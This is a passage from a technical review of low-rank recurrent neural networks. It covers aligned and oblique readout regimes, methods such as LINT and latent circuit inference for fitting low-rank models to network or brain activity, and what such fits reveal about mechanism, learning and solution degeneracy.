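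None of these proofs shows that a linear network must end up with low rank on every task. The number of available outer products grows with the number of inputs and outputs, and the two-phase analysis is already difficult with three decay rates.

### The size of the readout weights

In tanh networks, the initial size of the readout vector also affects which solution training finds. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues, in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, started from an identity. If the output is read directly from the states, as z = wᵀx, then

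z = ρ |w| |x|

where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the readout vector and the state. The task fixes the size of z. Take 512 units whose states are each about 1, so that |x| is about 23, and let the required output be 1. A small readout vector of length 1/√512 then needs ρ ≈ 1, so the activity must lie along w. A large one of length 1 needs ρ ≈ 0.04, which puts the activity almost at right angles to w. Schuessler and colleagues call the first case aligned and the second oblique.

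Networks of 512 tanh units were trained with noise on five tasks, starting from chaotic activity (g = 1.5). All weights could change, but the gap between small and large readout vectors persisted, and so did the aligned and oblique regimes. One comparison used an aligned and an oblique network of 256 units, on a task that required two outputs to trace a circle in either direction. The first two principal components of the activity reproduced 99 percent of the output's variance in the aligned network and 0.5 percent in the oblique one, which needed eight components to pass 90 percent. The activity was about equally low-dimensional in both, with 90 percent of its variance in four components for the aligned network and five for the oblique one.

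In feedforward networks, large readout weights lead to lazy learning. The same can happen in a recurrent network, but the solutions do not survive noise. On a sine-wave task, Schuessler and colleagues found four outcomes:

| Readout vector | Initial recurrent weights | Noise in training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Either | Either | Aligned: a stable oscillation that continues after the trained interval |
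| Large | g = 0.7 | No | Marginal: a tiny oscillation that noise destroys |
| Large | g above 1 | No | Lazy: correct output only during the trained interval, on top of chaotic activity |
| Large | Either | Yes | Oblique: a large oscillation almost perpendicular to w |

In the marginal case each unit's state is only about 1/√N, because a large readout vector can turn tiny activity into a full-size output. The eigenvalues that sustain this activity exceed 1 by only about 1/N, or 0.002 with 512 units. In the lazy case the weight changes were too small to push any eigenvalue out of the disk. The aligned and oblique networks each had a pair of eigenvalues outside the disk, and their real parts were larger in the oblique network. A small latent system can therefore generate an oblique network's activity, even though the main directions of that activity contribute almost nothing to the output.

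### How noise changes what training adds

Noise also changes the fourth premise, because correcting the average output no longer brings the loss to zero. With a large readout vector, random fluctuations along w reach the output at full size. Schuessler and colleagues analysed this in a linear network with a constant input, starting from W0 = 0. Training first corrects the average output, quickly, with a small piece proportional to w bᵀ. It then slowly adds a negative multiple of w wᵀ, which opposes any fluctuation along w. The strength λ of this feedback changes with learning time as

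λ = 1 − (3σ²ℓ + 1)^(1/3)

where σ² is the variance that noise alone gives each unit. The output variance falls as 1/(1 − λ). Reducing it to a quarter takes nine times as long as reducing it to a half. Both pieces write along w, so to leading order ΔW still has rank one, but the direction it reads turns from b toward w during training.

The linear network does not become oblique, because the input drives its main activity. To explain oblique solutions, Schuessler and colleagues studied a nonlinear network that sustains its own activity through a positive feedback eigenvalue λ₊, and calculated which λ₊ gives the smallest loss. Noise lowers the gain, as a random W0 does, so sustaining the activity takes stronger feedback. If noise alone gives each unit a standard deviation of 1, λ₊ must exceed about 1.6, instead of 1 without noise.

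Just above that minimum, noise moves the latent state a long way because displacements shrink slowly. At λ₊ = 1.7 the state rests 0.45 from zero and a displacement along it shrinks at a rate of 0.11, while at λ₊ = 3 the state rests 2.0 from zero and the rate is 0.71. Because the state is larger at λ₊ = 3, ρ has to be smaller for the same output, so less of the remaining fluctuation reaches the readout, which favours oblique solutions. Very strong positive feedback, however, saturates the units and weakens the negative feedback along w, so the best λ₊ is an intermediate value. The calculation assumed recurrent weights of rank two, so it explains why a low-rank network would become oblique but not why a nonlinear network trained with noise would become low-rank.

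### What the regimes mean for interpreting a network

In an aligned network, the output constrains the main activity, and networks trained from different random weights developed similar dynamics. Oblique networks differed more from each other on all five tasks. The gap was widest for the circle task and narrowest for the three-channel flip-flop. In the oblique circle network, the first two principal components rotated in the same direction whichever way the output turned. The opposing rotations were in components with little variance, so anyone looking only at the first two would have misidentified the mechanism.

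Schuessler and colleagues also briefly displaced the network state during a trial. In aligned networks, a push along the readout vector disturbed the later output about as much as a push along the main components. In oblique networks, it caused a large immediate error but disturbed the later output much less. Standard software initializes readout weights at the large scale, so modellers who keep the default and train with noise are likely to get oblique networks.

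Recordings from monkeys showed a graded version of the same contrast. During a cycling movement, the cosine between motor cortex activity and the best readout of hand velocity was only 0.04 to 0.07. The cosine was 0.17 to 0.23 when monkeys controlled a cursor through a readout that the experimenters had chosen, usually to lie along the main directions of activity. The cosine also depends on the number of recorded neurons, and the data sets differed in size and in how much they had been averaged, so the results establish an ordering but not two separate regimes.

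## Fitting a low-rank network to the activity of a full-rank one

Truncation and operative dimensions both start from the trained matrix W and keep as little of it as possible. The better of the two still left 15 dimensions for the context-dependent decision task, which is too many to plot. Valente and colleagues instead developed LINT (Low-rank Inference from Neural Trajectories), which trains a second network, constrained to have low-rank weights, to reproduce the activity of the first. LINT needs only the first network's activity and inputs, not W, so it also works on brain recordings, where the weights are unknown.

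When the unit outputs stay in a few dimensions, a low-rank network with the same activity must exist, because the matrix WP from the argument about activity and rank produces the same trajectories as W. LINT searches for the smallest rank that reproduces the activity well enough.

### The procedure

1. Run the trained network on trials of its task, and store the inputs and every unit's activity at every time step.
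2. Set up a second network with one unit for each recorded unit and recurrent weights of rank R, starting with R = 1. Give its connectivity vectors m and n and its input vectors random values.
3. Feed the second network the same inputs, and use backpropagation through time to adjust m, n and the input vectors until its activity matches the recording.
4. Measure the fit on new trials, raise R by one and repeat, until a higher rank no longer improves the fit.
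5. Take the SVD of the fitted weight matrix to get a unique set of vectors m and n, and write down the equations for the latent variables κ.

The loss in step 3 is

L = Σ_c Σ_i Σ_t [φ(x_i(t)) − φ(x̂_i(t))]²

where c runs over trials or trial conditions, i over units and t over time steps, x is the recorded state and x̂ the state of the fitted network. Step 5 is necessary because many vectors describe the same matrix. Doubling m and halving n, for example, changes nothing.

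The loss does not include the task's required output, so one can attach the original readout vector w to the fitted network and test whether it performs the task without having been trained on it. The loss also matches the two networks unit by unit, so a unit's role in the fitted network is a prediction about the same unit in the original.

Valente and colleagues measured the fit by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the summed squared error to the summed squared deviation of the activity from its mean. A perfect fit scores 1, and always predicting the mean scores 0. They fitted each network on 800 trials and tested it on 800 new ones.

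### Lower ranks than truncation

The first tests used full-rank vanilla networks that performed their tasks with 100 percent accuracy. A rank-one network accurately reproduced the original trajectories on the context-dependent decision task, and higher ranks improved the fit only marginally. A rank-two network was enough for the delayed match-to-sample task. Both fitted networks also performed their tasks when using the original readout. Truncated versions of W needed rank 4 or 5 to match the rank-one fit on the context-dependent task.

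Those results come from networks with initialization strength g = 0.1 for the context task and 0.8 for delayed match-to-sample. When Valente and colleagues raised g, up to 1 on the first task and 1.2 on the second, truncation performed much worse, while LINT worked as well as before. Truncating W damages W0, which ΔW depends on. LINT avoids this problem because the network it fits has no W0.

The comparison also favours LINT because LINT adjusts every vector to compensate for the low rank, while truncation leaves the remaining components unchanged. The initial weights W0 cannot explain the whole difference, because the weight change ΔW had a functional rank of four on the context task even when training started from zero weights.

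Part of the remaining difference probably comes from the input vectors, which LINT can change. Suppose a context cue drives the state along b, and part of W maps this activity, with equal strength, onto another direction p. If the cue stays on, the state settles at b + p. A fitted network with the input vector b + p reaches the same state without any recurrent contribution. In a linear network, with t in time constants, the component along p grows as 1 − (1 + t)e^(−t) in the original and as 1 − e^(−t) in the fit. The gap, te^(−t), peaks at 0.37 after one time constant and falls to 0.03 after five.

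So LINT can account for much of the recurrent weights' effect on a steady input by changing the input vectors instead. The fitted input vectors may therefore differ from the original ones, and the rank LINT finds reflects only the recurrent activity that an input could not reproduce.

### Recording only some of the units

To imitate experiments, which record only some of a circuit's neurons, Valente and colleagues fitted networks to the activity of random subsets of units in a full-rank network trained on the context task. With all units recorded, a fitted network of unrestricted rank slightly outperformed a rank-one network. The rank-one network did better on subsets, and its fit stayed good until only about 1 percent of the units remained, or five units in a network of 512. Low-rank networks had a similar advantage on the delayed match-to-sample task.

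A handful of units can stand in for the rest because the latent equation needs only a sum of tanh functions with the right shape, and the fit can enlarge the entries of n to make up for missing terms. How well this works depends on how long the network has to remember. Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, analysed a simplified model that stores one bit, and found that the error in the estimated growth rate of κ is proportional to

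T / √M

where T is the time scale of the latent variable, M is the number of recorded units, and M is much smaller than the network. The growth rate near zero is the overlap of m and n minus 1, which for a slow variable is close to zero. A random sample of M units misjudges the overlap by an amount proportional to 1/√M, and that error matters more when the true rate is smaller.

In the context task, the signals last 800 milliseconds, or eight time constants of a unit. A circuit that holds a memory for one second with neurons that respond in a millisecond has to span a thousand time constants. By this formula, reaching the same accuracy would take about 16,000 times as many recorded units. LINT refits the weights of the units it has, so it may do better than the formula predicts, but the 1 percent result comes from a task with a short memory.

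### How the fitted network selects a signal

In the rank-one network for the context task, the recurrent weights produce activity only along m. When Valente and colleagues projected the original network's activity onto m, the projection followed the accumulated evidence for one choice or the other, although nobody had specified that this direction should represent the choice.

To find out how the cue selects the evidence, they grouped the units by their entries in m, n and the input vectors. They found three populations, two of which had strong weights from the context cues. The mechanism is gain modulation, as in networks trained at rank one. Each cue saturates the units that feed the irrelevant signal into κ.

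The original network showed the same changes of gain in the same units. But its input weights showed no sign of separate populations, as plotting the weights from one cue against those from the other gave a single cloud. This would be expected if the fitted input vectors had absorbed part of the recurrent weights' effect on the cues.

In the rank-one fit, silencing either population ruined performance in one context but not the other, because the network kept integrating the same signal whichever cue was on. Valente and colleagues then silenced the same units in the original full-rank network and saw the same pattern of errors. General damage from losing many units should have worsened performance in both contexts, so this result is stronger evidence for the fit than a high R², which any network with similar trajectories can achieve.

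For the delayed match-to-sample task, the dynamics can be drawn in the plane of the two latent variables. Without input, the plane contains four stable fixed points, four saddles and an unstable fixed point at zero. While stimulus A is on, only the two lower stable points remain, and the flow turns slightly clockwise. A first A therefore moves the state to the lower right, where it stays through the delay, and a second A moves it to the lower left, which signals a match. While stimulus B is on, only the two upper stable points remain. A first B moves the state to the upper left, and a second B keeps it there, which also signals a match. These dynamics also predict responses to trials outside the training set, such as three stimuli in a row.

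### Recordings from monkeys

Valente and colleagues used the same procedure to fit recordings from the frontal cortex of two macaques performing the original version of the context task. They averaged the activity of 727 neurons in one animal and 574 in the other over trials of each of 72 conditions. They kept the first 12 principal components, subtracted each neuron's average over conditions, and held back eight conditions for testing. Rank-one networks reached an R² of 0.66 and 0.57, and higher ranks improved the fit only slightly. With a trained linear readout, the fitted networks also made the correct choices.

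Most neurons in the fitted networks had small weights, and silencing them (570 in the first animal's network and 389 in the second's) did not significantly reduce performance. The analysis assumes that the recorded area generates the choice from its inputs. If the choice signal came from elsewhere in the brain, the fitted network would still produce it through its recurrent weights.

### A circuit with one node per task variable

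LINT's fitted network is as large as the recording. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, fitted a circuit of only a few nodes instead. In their networks the nonlinearity acts on a unit's total input, so the state x is already the unit output. They modelled it as

x = Qκ, with dκ/dt = −κ + f(Cκ + Hu)

where each latent variable κ is the activity of one node, C holds the connections between nodes, H the input weights, and f is ReLU. The columns of Q have length one and are perpendicular to each other. Each column is the pattern of activity that one node produces across all the units. The loss adds the error in x to the error in the task output, which the nodes must also produce.

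If the fit is exact, and under some conditions on the activity, substituting x = Qκ into the equation of the large network gives

C = QᵀWQ

The small circuit thus describes what W does within the few directions that Q selects, whatever the rank of W. The formula also gives the change to W that produces a given change in the circuit. Adding δ q_i q_jᵀ to W, where q_i and q_j are columns of Q, changes the connection from node j to node i by δ and leaves all other connections in C unchanged.

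Langdon and Engel trained a network of 40 excitatory and 10 inhibitory units on the context task and fitted an eight-node circuit to its activity, with two nodes each for context, motion, colour and choice. The fit explained 96 percent of the variance in test data, and C closely resembled QᵀWQ. In the circuit, each context node inhibited the sensory nodes for the feature that was irrelevant in that context.

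They tested this by changing the weights of the original network. Weakening the inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes should let colour influence choices in the motion context, and weakening the connection from the red node to the right-choice node should make right choices rarer in the colour context. Both effects occurred. Each test changed W by a rank-one matrix spread over many connections, which nobody could have identified by looking at W.

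Because the loss includes the task output, a circuit might solve the task differently from the network and fit its activity only loosely. Langdon and Engel checked for this by shuffling the network's responses between trials, so that the circuit could still learn the task but had no consistent activity to match. Its connections then varied more from fit to fit than with the real responses. Fits to the same real network agreed closely. Across 200 trained networks, the connections of the best of 100 fits had an average correlation of 0.98 with those of the next nine.

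### Two mechanisms for the same task

LINT found that the cue lowers the gain of the units carrying the irrelevant signal, and latent circuit inference found that the cue inhibits them. However, the two methods were applied to different networks. In *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, Tolmachev and Engel (2025) trained networks of 100 ReLU, sigmoid or tanh units on the context task and fitted latent circuits that used the same function as the network. With ReLU and sigmoid units, the context nodes inhibited the irrelevant sensory nodes. With tanh units, the cue pushed the irrelevant nodes to the positive flat end of tanh and the relevant nodes to the negative flat end, so their contributions to the output cancelled until a stimulus moved the relevant nodes onto the steep part of the function.

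The two circuits predict different behaviour when the irrelevant signal is stronger than any in training. A strong enough signal overcomes inhibition, but it barely changes the output of a saturated tanh unit. When Tolmachev and Engel ran the original networks on such inputs, the irrelevant signal biased the choices of the ReLU and sigmoid networks but did not affect those of the tanh networks. The latent circuit and LINT results therefore both indicate that saturation blocks the irrelevant signal in tanh networks.

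The disagreement about the monkeys is harder to settle, because both groups fitted the same recordings but assumed different nonlinearities. LINT's input directions closely matched those found by earlier regression methods, and the irrelevant signal stays visible along them. The irrelevant signal was clearly suppressed along the latent circuit's directions. When Langdon and Engel set all connections between the latent circuit's nodes to zero, the fitted directions showed less suppression, so how suppressed the irrelevant signal appears depends on the choice of model.

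The best evidence for suppression in the monkeys comes from their errors. When the two features pointed to opposite choices, the irrelevant one was less suppressed on error trials than on correct ones. In a trained network, pushing the state along the latent circuit's motion direction changed the choices. Pushing it along a direction that a linear decoder had found for motion hardly changed them, even though activity along that direction clearly reflected irrelevant motion. Nobody has tried this intervention in the monkeys. The latent circuit explained 88 and 76 percent of the variance within its own eight directions in the two animals, but those directions held only 11 and 7 percent of the total variance. These figures are not comparable with LINT's R², which covers all the neurons after preprocessing.

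### Adding noise to the latent variables

LINT treats the fitted network as deterministic, so differences between repeated trials have to come from the inputs or the starting state. In 2024, Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues, in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, put the randomness into the latent equation:

dκ_r/dt = −κ_r + (1/N) Σ_j n_{r,j} φ(x_j) + noise

The noise can push the state only along the vectors m. This assumption keeps the system R-dimensional, because independent noise in each unit would spread the state over all N directions.

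With noise, the recording no longer determines the path of κ, so the method follows many guesses of κ at once. At each time step it drops guesses that fit the data poorly and duplicates good ones, moves each guess forward by blending the network's prediction with the new data, and weights each new guess by how well it accounts for the recording. Multiplying the average weights from all time steps gives an estimate of the probability that the network would produce the recording. Training adjusts m, n and the size of the noise to raise a lower bound on the logarithm of that probability.

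Pals and colleagues first tested this on networks whose dynamics they knew. They fitted a network to very noisy observations of a rank-two network trained to oscillate, and it recovered both the oscillation and the amount of noise in the latent variables. With too few guesses, or with guesses that ignored the new data, the fit got the amount of latent noise wrong. Another rank-two network remembered one of eight angles using a ring of nearly stable states, and the fit recovered the ring.

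Allowing for noise can greatly reduce the number of latent variables needed. On one minute of human EEG from 64 electrodes, the noisy network matched the accuracy of an earlier deterministic method with three latent dimensions, where the earlier method needed 16. Some of the apparent complexity of a recording may therefore be randomness that a deterministic model can fit only with extra dimensions.

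Pals and colleagues also showed how to find every fixed point of a low-rank network if φ consists of straight segments, as ReLU does. Each ReLU unit divides the state space in two, so 100 units can create 2¹⁰⁰ regions in which the dynamics are linear. In a rank-two network without input, however, the state stays in a plane, and 100 lines cut a plane into at most

1 + 100 + 4950 = 5051

regions. Solving two linear equations in each of them finds every fixed point. The network with the ring had 17, and an approximate search with the same computing budget generally missed some. The minimization of Sussillo and Barak offers no such guarantee, but it works with tanh.

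### Which latent variables, and which units

When R is above one, the fitted matrix does not determine the individual latent variables. If M has the vectors m as its columns and N has the vectors n, then MNᵀ equals (MT)(T⁻¹Nᵀ) for any invertible R-by-R matrix T, so T can mix the latent variables without changing W. LINT resolves the ambiguity with the SVD, which makes the m vectors perpendicular to one another and the n vectors perpendicular to one another, but these directions need not correspond to separate parts of the computation.

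Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Factorized Low-Rank RNN Framework for Uncovering Independent Neural Latent Dynamics*, divided the latent variables into groups and penalized statistical dependence between groups, while leaving variables within a group free to interact. They simulated 20 observed channels driven by two independent systems of three variables each. The factorized network, a standard low-rank network and LINT all reconstructed the observations about equally well (R² of about 0.85) and estimated the connectivity matrix W equally well. Only the factorized network recovered the two systems. Its measure of dependence between the groups was about 0.13, close to the true value of 0.1, compared with 0.86 for the standard low-rank network. The user must choose the number and size of the groups, and the method suits only computations that divide into independent parts, such as a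 flip-flop task in which each channel stores its own bit.

A similar ambiguity affects the units. In their theory of latent processing units, which are small dynamical systems that a network's weights produce, Dinc and colleagues read κ from the unit outputs r along n, as κ = (1/N)nᵀr, instead of from the state along m. The equation for κ keeps the same form.

In a low-rank network, a unit's entries in m determine how its activity reflects κ, and its entries in n determine whether it influences κ. Dinc and colleagues added 100 units to a rank-two network trained on the two-channel flip-flop, with nonzero entries in m and zeros in n. The added units reflected the stored bits as clearly as the original units did, but strong external input to them left the bits unchanged, even after random connections joined the two groups. A method that uses only activity could easily assign such units nonzero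 entries in n, because κ can be read from their outputs just as well. Silencing them in the original network would reveal the mistake, which is another reason to follow every fit with an intervention.

The table compares the fitting methods, including *JEDI*, whose tests come next.

| Method | What it fits | Main assumption | Test with a known answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINT (Valente and colleagues) | A low-rank network with one unit per recorded unit | Known inputs, no noise in the dynamics | Trained low-rank networks |
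| Latent circuit (Langdon and Engel) | A few nodes and their pattern across the units | Each node stands for one task variable | None in advance; changes to the original network's weights |
| Stochastic low-rank network (Pals and colleagues) | A low-rank network and the size of its noise | Noise acts only along m | Trained rank-two networks |
| Factorized low-rank network (Li and colleagues) | A low-rank network with separate groups of latent variables | The groups are independent, and their number is known | Two simulated systems |
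| *JEDI* | A network that generates low-rank weights for each trial | The chosen rank is right, and no explicit inputs are needed | A network trained on many tasks, and simulated networks |

### Weights that change from trial to trial

*JEDI* uses the same loss as LINT but fits many conditions together. It learns a short list of numbers for each trial, and a feedforward network shared across trials turns that list into the trial's vectors m and n. Trials with similar dynamics get similar lists. In simulations, a version that generated full-rank weights reconstructed the activity well but was much worse than the low-rank version at predicting new trials from a task's average list, so the low rank helped here, as it had with LINT's subsets of units.

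The fitted networks receive no task inputs, so their recurrent weights have to account for any effect of an input. In one experiment, a random network received sine waves of 1 to 10 cycles per second. As the frequency rose, the eigenvalues of the weights that *JEDI* inferred spread further along the imaginary axis, although the network's actual weights stayed the same. LINT can make the opposite error and attribute recurrent activity to inputs.

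The most demanding test used a tanh network trained on many tasks, including one in which it must remember a direction and later respond in that direction. Earlier work had mapped the network's fixed points in this task. *JEDI* treated the context, stimulus, memory and response phases as separate dynamical systems, fitted 2,880 trials covering 36 directions, and reached an R² of 0.94. It found a single central fixed point in the context phase and, later in the trial, an approximate ring of fixed points arranged by direction, which closely resembled the known arrangement. This is stronger evidence than a test on a low-rank network, because the original had learned without a rank limit. However, the fit did not recover the single weight matrix that the original used in all four phases, with only its inputs changing.

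## What an extracted model shows about the original network

A small model extracted from a trained network can match the original in activity, task performance, mechanism or weights. A match in one respect does not guarantee a match in the others, so each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same activity | A high R² on trials that played no part in the fitting | Whether inputs or recurrent weights produce the activity |
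| Same task performance | Correct output through the original readout vector w | Whether the original solves the task in another way |
| Same mechanism | A change to the original network has the effect that the model predicts | Parts of the mechanism that the change did not touch |
| Same weights | A direct comparison with the original weight matrix | How either network would learn something new |

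When a network's output depends on directions with little variance, as in the oblique networks, a model of its main components would fit the activity with a high R² but produce a poor output. Correct performance is weak evidence about the mechanism. The rank-one and rank-three networks of Zhang and colleagues both solved the context-dependent decision task but selected the relevant signal in different ways. Evidence about the mechanism has to come from interventions, such as when Valente and colleagues silenced units of the original network that LINT had linked to one context.

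### Which weights a fit can recover

Even a perfect fit to the activity need not recover the weights, because parts of a low-rank matrix can have no effect on the dynamics. The effective connectivity is the matrix without those parts. To compute it, one replaces each vector n with ñ, its projection onto the space spanned by the vectors m and the input vectors:

W_eff = (1/N) (m₁ñ₁ᵀ + … + m_Rñ_Rᵀ)

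A linear network of three units shows why the part of n perpendicular to both m and b has no effect on κ. Let m = (1, 2, 2) and b = (1, 0, 0), so that the state x = κm + vb is (κ + v, 2κ, 2κ). The vectors n = (2, 1, 2) and n = (2, 11, −8) differ by ten times (0, 1, −1), which is perpendicular to m and b. They therefore have the same projection onto the plane spanned by m and b, (2, 1.5, 1.5). Both give nᵀx = 8κ + 2v, so κ follows the same equation in both networks, although the largest entry of mnᵀ is 4 in the first and 22 in the second.

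With tanh units, the extra part still cancels in this example because units 2 and 3 have the same entries in m and b, so they are always in the same state. In a larger network, the cancellation depends on the average entry of n over units that share the same entries in m and b. If all entries come from one multivariate normal distribution, that average is a weighted sum of the entries in m and b, which is the part of n that the projection keeps. The remainder averages to zero, apart from a random error that shrinks as 1/√N.

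To test LINT against known weights, Valente and colleagues trained low-rank networks of 512 units on four tasks, using the smallest rank that could solve each task. They then fitted networks of the same size and rank to the trained networks' activity.

| Task | Rank | Correlation of raw weights | Correlation of effective connectivity | R² of the activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision about one noisy signal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
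| Working memory (difference between two successive values) | 2 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Context-dependent decision | 1 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Delayed match-to-sample | 2 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.98 |

All the fitted networks performed their tasks with the original readout. Their raw weights matched the originals only loosely, but their effective connectivity matched closely on three of the four tasks. On delayed match-to-sample, the original and fitted effective matrices had a correlation of 0.63, so they shared only about 40 percent of their variance, even though this fit had the highest R² for activity. A close fit to the trajectories is therefore not reliable evidence that LINT has recovered the connectivity.

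Part of the reason may be that the projection assumes a single population of units. In the earlier two-population network with three stable states, n is on average −0.16m in one population and 5m in the other, but its projection over the whole network is about 0.04m. Replacing n with this projection keeps the total overlap at 0.5, but the feedback never rises above that value, so only the stable state at zero survives. For such networks, one has to project within each population separately. Delayed match-to-sample probably needs several populations, because LINT's model of a full-rank network on this task had four stable states and a single population supports at most two. The single-population assumption cannot be the whole explanation, because context-dependent decisions also need several populations and gave 0.99.

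The recordings may also constrain the weights too little. A match-to-sample network spends much of each trial at a few stable states, so its trajectories contain little information about the flow elsewhere. Fitting the model to trials that start from many states would test this.

These tests also favoured LINT, because the original networks had exactly the rank that LINT assumed and no random part W0. A network with full-rank weights has no original vectors m and n to compare with the fitted ones, so the evidence for a shared mechanism comes from interventions.

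### Identical behaviour, different learning

The parts of n that effective connectivity omits can still influence what the network learns next. In *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs*, Ger and Barak worked this out for a rank-one linear network with one input and one output. With o(n, m) for the overlap of n and m, the network reduces to

dκ/dt = −κ + o(n, m)κ + o(n, b)v

z = o(w, m)κ + o(w, b)v

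where v is the smoothed input. Four overlaps therefore fix the response to every input, and with it the loss. Ger and Barak call them loss-visible. Six further quantities do not appear in these equations: o(b, m), o(n, w), and the overlap of each of the four vectors with itself, which measures its size. They are loss-invisible, but they affect the gradient steps. The ten numbers together determine the whole course of learning.

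Suppose the loss would fall if o(n, m) were larger. Gradient descent then moves n toward m and m toward n, which raises the overlap at a rate proportional to o(m, m) + o(n, n). In the three-unit example, this sum is 3 + 3 = 6 for n = (2, 1, 2) and 3 + 63 = 66 for n = (2, 11, −8). The same gradient with respect to the overlap therefore changes it eleven times faster in the second network, although the two networks behave identically before training. The other two invisible quantities, o(b, m) and o(n, w), link the four visible overlaps, so a gradient with respect to one also changes others.

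Ger and Barak built two networks with the same visible overlaps and different invisible ones. Their internal dynamics and outputs were indistinguishable, even with noise added to the input. When both were then trained on the fading-memory task, one network's loss plateaued before falling, while the other's fell without a plateau. The ten equations predicted both loss curves.

An extracted model can match everything a network does now and still mispredict how it will respond to retraining. LINT is prone to this error because the activity it fits doesn't determine the part of n perpendicular to that activity. The scaling of m and n can also cause errors. Doubling m and halving n leaves W unchanged, but it alters how fast their overlap changes during training if m and n are adjusted separately. Retraining the original and extracted models on the same new task and comparing their learning curves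 would be a stricter test than comparing their present behaviour.

Which overlaps are visible depends on the nonlinearity. With a squashing function similar to tanh, the gain depends on how widely the units' states are spread, so o(m, m), o(b, b) and o(b, m) enter the equation for κ. Only o(n, n), o(w, w) and o(n, w) remain invisible.

These remaining quantities can retain traces of past training. Ger and Barak used the ten equations to simulate ten pairs of networks with identical starting values. In each pair, one network learned a one-channel flip-flop and the other learned to integrate a stimulus, and then both learned to imitate the same third network. With a small amount of noise added to the overlaps, a classifier could still identify which task a network had learned first from the invisible overlaps, but it did no better than chance with the visible ones.

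In linear networks, by contrast, all ten overlaps returned to their earlier values after training on one decay rate, then another, then the first again. This happened because gradient descent in small steps conserves certain combinations of the weights. Noisy training targets broke this conservation, and so did the Adam optimizer.

The theory covers rank-one networks without a random part W0, and its nonlinear version assumes that the entries of the vectors stay approximately normal, which fails at large learning rates. It also assumes that training adjusts m and n, but most of the full-rank networks discussed so far were trained by adjusting W directly. The ten equations therefore do not predict how those networks would learn, but there is also no reason to expect that a model could predict this just by matching their present behaviour.

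### One network and others trained on the same task

Even a faithful model describes only the network it came from. Networks that perform a task equally well can differ internally, which researchers call solution degeneracy. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021), networks with identical hyperparameters solved several tasks in qualitatively different ways, although their reduced dynamics fell into a handful of types. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks with adjustable time constants also solved one task with several internal structures, but the relative independence of the units that produced the theta rhythm largely persisted across training runs. Distinguishing that persistent feature from accidental ones required comparing multiple runs.

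Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured how much networks trained on the same task differ in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained 3,400 vanilla networks on four tasks: the flip-flop, delayed comparison of two pulses, generating sine waves, and tracking a position from velocity signals. For each condition, they compared 50 networks that started from different random weights and stopped training at similar losses.

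One study measured differences in dynamics by fitting a linear operator to each network's activity in a higher-dimensional space, then comparing two operators after the rotation or reflection that best aligned them. It measured differences in weights as the distance between two matrices after reordering the units to match as closely as possible. For behaviour, it measured the spread of errors when the delay or the whole trial was twice as long as in training.

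| Change | Differences in dynamics | Differences in weights | Differences in behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Smaller | Larger | Smaller |
| Richer learning | Smaller | Larger | Larger |
| More units, with equally rich learning | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |
| Penalty that favours low-rank or sparse weights | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |

Huang and colleagues made tasks harder by adding channels, lengthening the delay or requiring an additional output. Fewer dynamics could solve the harder tasks, so a latent dynamical system extracted from one network is more likely to hold for others trained on the same task. But the weights differed more between networks, perhaps because they have to change more from their random starting values to solve harder tasks. Conclusions about dynamics drawn from an extracted model may therefore generalize to other networks even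 when conclusions about individual connections do not.

A penalty that favors low rank makes independently trained networks more alike, so agreement among several low-rank networks is not evidence that unconstrained networks would also agree.

Agreement among unconstrained networks also does not show that the task has only one solution. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained 40 networks on each of three tasks, with g between 0.01 and 1.5. On context-dependent integration, all 40 developed the usual line of fixed points for each context, and their activity patterns were almost perfectly predictable from one another.

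Qian and Pehlevan then trained a new network with an added penalty that grew with how well linear combinations of its unit outputs predicted those of an earlier network. The penalty excluded the activity that the readout uses, because any two networks that solve the task must share it. They penalized prediction in this direction because, in the other, a network could keep the old solution and hide it by adding enough irrelevant activity.

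The penalized networks solved context-dependent integration without line attractors. Their activity oscillated around unstable fixed points, and the shape of the trajectory, rather than its location, distinguished the two contexts. On the three-channel flip-flop, the first penalized network had no stable fixed point for any of the eight memories. A second, penalized for resembling either earlier network, had unstable fixed points at the eight corners. In a task that required remembering an angle, activity kept rotating through the delay instead of settling on the usual ring of resting states, but the order of the angles stayed intact.

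These networks usually performed somewhat worse than the standard ones under training conditions, and their flip-flop outputs were slightly imperfect. They did better on some unusual trials, such as very noisy ones, which indicates that they were not poor copies of the standard solution. Line attractors are one way to integrate a signal, and ordinary training strongly favours them. The varied solutions in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* do not contradict this, because Qian and Pehlevan found uniform solutions on three simple memory and integration tasks and noted that standard networks already vary on others, such as timing tasks.

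In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) studied which preferences, such as one for small weights, lead to which solution. Their linear network receives a pulse and must output its size after a delay of T time constants. If large weights are penalized, the best solution has rank one and stores the pulse as persistent activity along the readout direction. Gradient descent starting from small weights finds nearly the same solution.

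If activity is penalized instead, a better solution is to keep the signal small during the delay and amplify it just before the readout. A chain of units does this, with each unit passing a stronger signal to the next until it reaches the readout direction at time T. The penalty is the squared length of the state, summed over time. For N units it is at least T/N, and a chain gets within a factor of about π of that bound. With 100 units and T = 5, the chain's penalty is about 0.16, compared with at least eT, or about 13.6, for a single decaying variable along the readout direction.

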